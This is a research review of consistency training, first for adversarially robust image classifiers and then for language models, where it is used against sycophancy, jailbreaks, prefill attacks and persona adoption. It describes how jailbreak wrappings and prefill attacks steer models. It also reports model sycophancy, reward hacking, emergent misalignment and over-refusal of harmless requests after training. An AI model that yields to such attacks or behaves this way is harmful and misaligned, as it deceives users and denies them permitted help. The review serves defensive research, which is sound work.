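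The first experiment penalized differences between the current model's predictions on each clean image and on its attacked copy. This narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Squared difference worked better than KL but lowered clean accuracy the most. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the penalty's gradient became larger than the cross-entropy gradient. In ordinary adversarial training, the cross-entropy gradient kept growing while the model overfitted.

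These results suggest that the penalty works mainly by making it harder to memorize the labels of attacked training images. The penalty also led to a flatter minimum of the loss at the end of training. Making memorization harder doesn't require the attack's outcome to carry any special information. But it can't fully explain why the penalty helps, because the clean penalty in Tack and colleagues' experiment also constrains the model, yet lowered its robust accuracy.

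Zhang and colleagues then borrowed from Mean Teacher to get a better target. A teacher with averaged weights predicts on the clean image, and the penalty pulls the student's prediction on the attacked image towards the teacher's. They also changed the attack to increase both the classification loss and the disagreement with the teacher. The penalty starts only at epoch 100, when the student is already fairly accurate. Starting it in the first epoch lowered clean accuracy from 83.56% to 79.46% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.75% to 49.63%.

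The next table compares this method with the attacked-view penalty for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack is the best among the saved checkpoints. The last column is the difference in accuracy between attacked training and test images at the end of training, measured with a 10-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
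| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 points |
| With attacked-view penalty | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 points |
| With clean teacher | 83.56% | 50.75% | 17.41 points |
| TRADES | 82.69% | 49.57% | 26.17 points |
| TRADES with attacked-view penalty | 82.94% | 49.34% | 12.25 points |
| TRADES with clean teacher | 82.36% | 51.16% | 15.50 points |

The clean teacher beat the attacked-view penalty by 1.6 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 1.8 with TRADES. So attacking both views isn't always necessary. A clean target can work better if it comes from a good enough teacher, as one would expect from FixMatch and Mean Teacher.

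In the TRADES rows, adding the attacked-view penalty gave the smallest gap of all, but accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower than with TRADES alone. A small gap is not a goal in itself, because a model can narrow it by doing worse on the training images without doing better on new ones.

Averaging the weights may explain part of the teacher's advantage, because it improves robustness even without a consistency penalty. In an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, a student trained without averaging had almost the same gap and eventually reached similar accuracy under the 10-step PGD attack. They conclude that the penalty reduces overfitting and that averaging adds a little accuracy. They did not repeat the ablation with AutoAttack, and they leave the theoretical link between consistency and robust overfitting to future work.

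### Content, style and the attack

In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to derive a penalty on attacked views from a causal model of images. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Training pulls the representations of two views of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart. Pushing them apart prevents the network from giving every image the same representation.

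In the adversarial version, an attack perturbs both views to maximize this loss. Unlike the attack of Tack and colleagues, it directly searches for disagreement between the views. Training then matches the attacked views with each other and the clean views with each other.

The causal argument starts from the assumptions that an image results from its content and its style, that the two are independent, and that only the content determines the label. An augmentation then counts as an intervention on style. Since style doesn't affect the label, the prediction shouldn't depend on which augmentation is used in training. Xu and colleagues extend this argument to the path from the image through its attacked version to the prediction, and require the result of the whole path to be independent of style.

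Their penalty compares the two attacked views indirectly. For each view, it computes the attacked view's similarity to the original image and to the same view before the attack. It turns each similarity into a probability by comparing it with the similarities for other images in the batch, then multiplies the two probabilities. The penalty is the KL divergence between the products for the two augmentations.

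Xu and colleagues state that this implicitly makes both similarities independent of style, but equal products don't guarantee that. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 on one view and 0.4 and 0.75 on the other, both products are 0.30, so the penalty for that image is zero even though neither similarity matches across the views.

The causal assumptions also cover attacks less fully than augmentations. An attacked image depends on the model's weights as well as on content and style, and the causal graph in the paper includes this dependence. If a model relies on background colour, an attack will exploit it, and the attack's effect may change when an augmentation alters the colours. Training the model out of this may be useful, but the way photographs are produced does not imply that attacks on different views should have the same effect.

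With an attack size of zero, the penalty reduces to an existing one for clean views. The same argument therefore supports both versions and gives no reason to expect the attacked version to work better. Xu and colleagues use both, with equal weight.

Combining the two penalties brought modest gains in robustness. The models were pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and a classifier was then trained in one of three ways: on fixed representations of clean images, on fixed representations of attacked images, or by updating the whole network on attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points over basic adversarial contrastive learning, and by 0.1 to 0.4 points over a stronger version called DynACL. Clean accuracy improved more, by up to 4.5 points. With pretraining on CIFAR-10 and testing on STL-10, the gain under AutoAttack reached 2.9 points. Because these models use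 both penalties, the scores don't show how much the penalty on attacked views contributes.

### The same label without the same response

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues question whether a model should respond identically to different attacked versions of an image. Robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same, but they argue that the model's internal representations should still change with the input. Ideally, if an input moves halfway from the clean image to the attacked one, the representation in every layer also moves halfway.

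Wang and colleagues experimented on images near the decision boundary, meaning correctly classified images that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed the model's final robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. They infer that full-strength attacks on boundary images mostly add noise that complicates the decision boundary. If so, the attacked predictions on these images may also be a poor basis for a consistency penalty, although the experiment didn't test that.

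Their own penalty allows such changes. It uses a mixture of the clean predictions as the target for a mixture of the attacked views. If the clean views give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target for an equal mixture is 0.8. The two predictions may remain different, whereas the penalty of Tack and colleagues pushes the predictions on the attacked views to be the same.

Neither of the two theorems supporting the method proves that it makes a model robust. One shows that enough additional unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust error when the data come from a simple bell-shaped distribution. Wang and colleagues instead use augmented copies of the training images, which don't provide the independent data that the theorem requires.

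The other theorem describes which properties of the model the penalty restricts as the attack size goes to zero. In this limit, the attacked views become the clean ones, and the theorem reduces to an existing one about mixing clean inputs. The paper describes the penalty as restricting derivatives of all orders, but the formula starts with the second derivative. The penalty therefore limits how sharply the model's response bends and does not limit its slope. In this limit, a model can have a steep, constant slope that makes it easy to attack and still receive no penalty.

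In the linear example, the clean scores were 1.2 and 0.8, with an average of 1.0, and the attack subtracted 0.9 from each. The equal mixture of the attacked views has a score of 0.1, so its squared difference from the clean target of 1.0 is 0.81. The penalty discourages the attack's effect because its target is clean. The theorem can't account for this term, which disappears in the limit as the attack shrinks to zero.

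Wang and colleagues tested the penalty together with weaker attacks on boundary images. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.9%, compared with 47.7% for the attacked-view penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On a Wide ResNet, it was 51.8%, compared with 50.8%. In an ablation, the clean target and the weaker attacks each improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the lead on the Wide ResNet doesn't come from the clean target alone.

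## Consistency training in language models

A language model's answer can change when its prompt changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a model may answer a maths question correctly but give a wrong answer if the user suggests it first, a tendency to agree with the user that researchers call sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply with a jailbreak, which puts the same request inside a role-play or another framing meant to get around the refusal. Consistency training treats the plain prompt and the version with the added suggestion or framing as two views of one input, and trains the model to respond to the second as it would to the first.

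### The answer to the plain prompt as the target

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, worked on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A hint in the prompt can sway such a model, which then often argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

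1. Give the model a plain question and record its response, including the reasoning.
2. Add text to the question that favours one answer, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response to the wrapped question.

Because the choice is random, the hint is sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore hints and not to contradict them.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Write x for the plain prompt, x′ for the wrapped one, and y for the response that the original model gave to x. The BCT loss is

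−Σₜ ln f( yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

where yₜ is the t-th token of the response. As in UDA, the target is fixed and comes from the less altered view. But UDA recomputes its targets as the model changes, while BCT records them once, before training.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply BCT to jailbreaks as well as sycophancy, and introduce activation consistency training (ACT). Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. ACT trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match the original model's activations on the plain one. The loss is the average, over tokens t and layers l, of

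‖ hₜ,ₗ(x′) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x) ‖²

where h gives the activations of the model in training and h⁰ those of the original model, which stay fixed.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on questions wrapped in text suggesting a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the plain questions. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%, so activation consistency training (ACT) matches activations at every layer.

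ACT compares only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, very few tokens may be left to compare.

An example from Irpan and colleagues pairs the plain prompt "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5" with a wrapped version that begins "A math expert usually answers (B)." If the model answers "(A)" to the plain prompt but gives "(A)" a probability of only 0.30 on the wrapped one, the BCT loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20, assuming the answer is a single token. The loss falls to 0.11 if the probability rises to 0.90.

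ACT compares activations on the tokens of the question, not the answer. For example, if one token's activations at one layer consisted of two numbers rather than thousands, and were (1.0, 0.2) on the plain prompt and (0.6, 0.5) on the wrapped one, they would contribute 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the average.

### A clean target and a fixed set of wrappings

Both methods pair a clean view with one that may be adversarial, so they resemble TRADES more than the penalty between two attacked views. The main reason for using the clean view as the target also applies here, because a model that refuses a plain harmful request gives a better answer to that request than to its jailbroken version.

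Unlike TRADES, which computes new perturbations at every training step, BCT and ACT use wrappings prepared in advance. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model refused in plain form and answered in wrapped form, so the wrappings worked at the start. Wrappings that stop working as training changes the model are not replaced. The loss therefore measures average disagreement over a list of wrappings, not the worst disagreement an attacker could cause. Wrappings also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit to define which ones count.

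### Results on sycophancy

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs in which the user suggests an answer. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. On question sets not used in training, this rate fell from 23% to 3%. A control model, fine-tuned on its own responses to plain prompts, had a rate of 16%, so most of the improvement came from the pairing.

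Irpan and colleagues trained five newer models on the same questions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. "Older answers" means fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer its response to the plain prompt over its response to the wrapped prompt.

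| Model | Original | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

BCT and ACT improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less sycophantic before training, and gained 3 points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT.

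BCT and ACT reach similar scores in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

### Jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests

For jailbreaks, each model trained on between 830 and 1,330 examples. Irpan and colleagues then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so they also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful, using XSTest and part of WildJailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where "older answers" came from Gemini 2.0 Flash:

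| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. ACT led to fewer of these refusals but stopped far fewer attacks. BCT's effect on harmless requests varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, it reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0% and left the XSTest score unchanged at 93.0%. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen because they look dangerous, so they are weak evidence about refusals in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding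 harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unwanted refusals, but they did not test this.

### Fresh targets

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model should supply its own targets because stored responses go stale in two ways. If a developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, training on old responses teaches it the old rules. Old responses may also come from a weaker model, and training on them may reduce the new model's abilities to that level.

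The first point follows from the method and was not tested experimentally. The evidence on the second is mixed. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the sycophancy questions cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiments, the stored responses came from the previous generation of the same model family, and training on them did much less harm, with MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with BCT. It also led to fewer unwanted refusals than BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on Gemma 3 4B it reduced successful ClearHarm attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. Fresh targets therefore seem to matter most when the stored responses come from a much weaker model.

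### MLP states and attention weights

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match two other internal quantities in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Each layer has an attention part, which sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalizes the JS divergence between the attention weights on the plain and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalizes the cosine distance between the MLP's intermediate activations on the two prompts, which depends on the activations' direction but not their size.

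The table averages results over five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The first column shows the rate of biased reasoning after training divided by the rate before training. The second shows the share of sycophantic answers on a separate Anthropic benchmark.

| Training | Biased reasoning rate, relative to original | Anthropic sycophancy test | Successful attacks, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
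| Original | 1.00 | 90% | 35% |
| BCT | 0.78 | 78% | 36% |
| ACT | 0.04 | 80% | unclear |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 84% | 37% |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 84% | 27% |

(Gautam and colleagues give a jailbreak figure for ACT in one table and state in another that they did not test it.)

The three methods that match internal quantities almost eliminated sycophancy on the first test, while BCT reduced it only a little. BCT also did not reduce jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 27B, the success rate of ClearHarm attacks went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. The two groups used different jailbreaks and training data. Gautam and colleagues also trained small LoRA adapters on at most 175 retained harmful requests per model, while Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate for each method. BCT may have had too little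 training in the later study, but neither paper tests this.

AttCT had opposite effects on different models, which its average doesn't show. It halved the attack success rate on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

### Four more kinds of wrapping

Gautam and colleagues also tried consistency training on four other problems, and BCT did best on all of them.

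In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. These attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 on Gemma 3 27B. After BCT, the increase was zero on both. The training included ordinary examples of refusals, so the consistency penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

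ACT and AttCT can't work here because the attacker's words come after the prompt, and a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. The activations on the prompt are therefore identical with and without the attack, so there is no difference to penalize.

The second problem arises when a prompt lists harmless biographical facts about a notorious person and the model begins to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a Gemma model took on harmful identities 93% of the time. BCT reduced this to zero for all 44 people and characters tested, although training used only one. MLPCT did the same but also lowered the alignment score for benign figures from 90 to 60 out of 100.

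The third is a conversation in which the user rejects every answer. After 20 rejections in ordinary chats, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's responses contained strong expressions of distress. BCT reduced this to zero, while the other three methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. Most of the conversation has no counterpart in the plain prompt, so it is unclear what the activations should match.

The last problem involves models fine-tuned on harmful advice under a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour. These models behaved well without the prompt but gave harmful answers in 29% to 40% of cases when it was restored. Fine-tuning on fewer than 200 of the model's own responses, generated without the prompt, reduced this rate to nearly zero. The reduction also held for paraphrases of the prompt, though not fully for the most explicit instructions to be malicious.

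Training on one problem can also affect another. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the biased reasoning rate to 0.42 of its original value, even though it did not reduce jailbreaks. BCT on repeated rejection raised a ClearHarm score from 0.49 to 0.87, but Gautam and colleagues describe this as a rise in successful attacks in the main text and as a rise in refusals in the appendix. Until they correct one of these descriptions, the result can't support either conclusion.

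### When the plain answer is bad

The model's answer to the plain prompt may be wrong or harmful, and consistency training then copies it to the wrapped prompt. Chua and colleagues did not filter out wrong answers. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control model, so copying did little visible harm to accuracy, but it did not correct the mistakes either. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained only on prompts where the model's original behaviour was safe.

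Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the objection directly. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied consistency training. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model with a spurious correlation relies on an irrelevant feature of the input. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour over 20 runs:

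| Behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy rose in 18 of the 20 ACT runs. The BCT results varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic before training, so the recorded answers were often sycophantic too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain prompt in their printed example asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't propose an answer for the model to agree with.

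If the same objection held here, reward hacking and emergent misalignment would have increased, but both fell sharply. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They found that two Llama models of different sizes responded much more similarly on the sycophancy task than on the reward-hacking task. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model on two prompts.

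The risk also depends on earlier training. Across the methods tested, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but did not change in versions already trained to follow instructions. The paper recommends correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

### Unfamiliar wrappings and attackers who adapt

A model could learn to ignore the wrappings in its training data and remain vulnerable to others. Chua and colleagues trained only on suggested answers and tested eight other biases, including these:

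| Bias in the prompt | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the average by 16 points, of which the control accounts for 5. It had no effect on sensitivity to the order of the options, for which there is no plain version of the prompt because the options must come in some order. It also did not make answers more consistent when the question itself was reworded. Varying the hint's wording in training helped, much as varied augmentations helped UDA. Training with many paraphrases of the hint left 63% of the bias on the other eight types, compared with 80% when the hint always had the same wording.

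Irpan and colleagues tested jailbreaks from both inside and outside the training data but did not report the two groups separately. Improvements can be narrow. Gautam and colleagues found that AttCT removed 98% of the biased reasoning on one sycophancy test but lowered sycophantic answers on Anthropic's test only from 90% to 84%.

The effect of BCT can also depend on the position of the wrapping. After BCT on repeated rejection, Gemma 3 27B's average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when facts about a notorious person came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after it.

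These tests all use wrappings chosen without regard to the trained model. An attacker could instead try many new wrappings against the model and keep the ones that work. Image defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues report an adapted attack. The 2.9% success rate on ClearHarm is therefore an estimate for that collection of jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.
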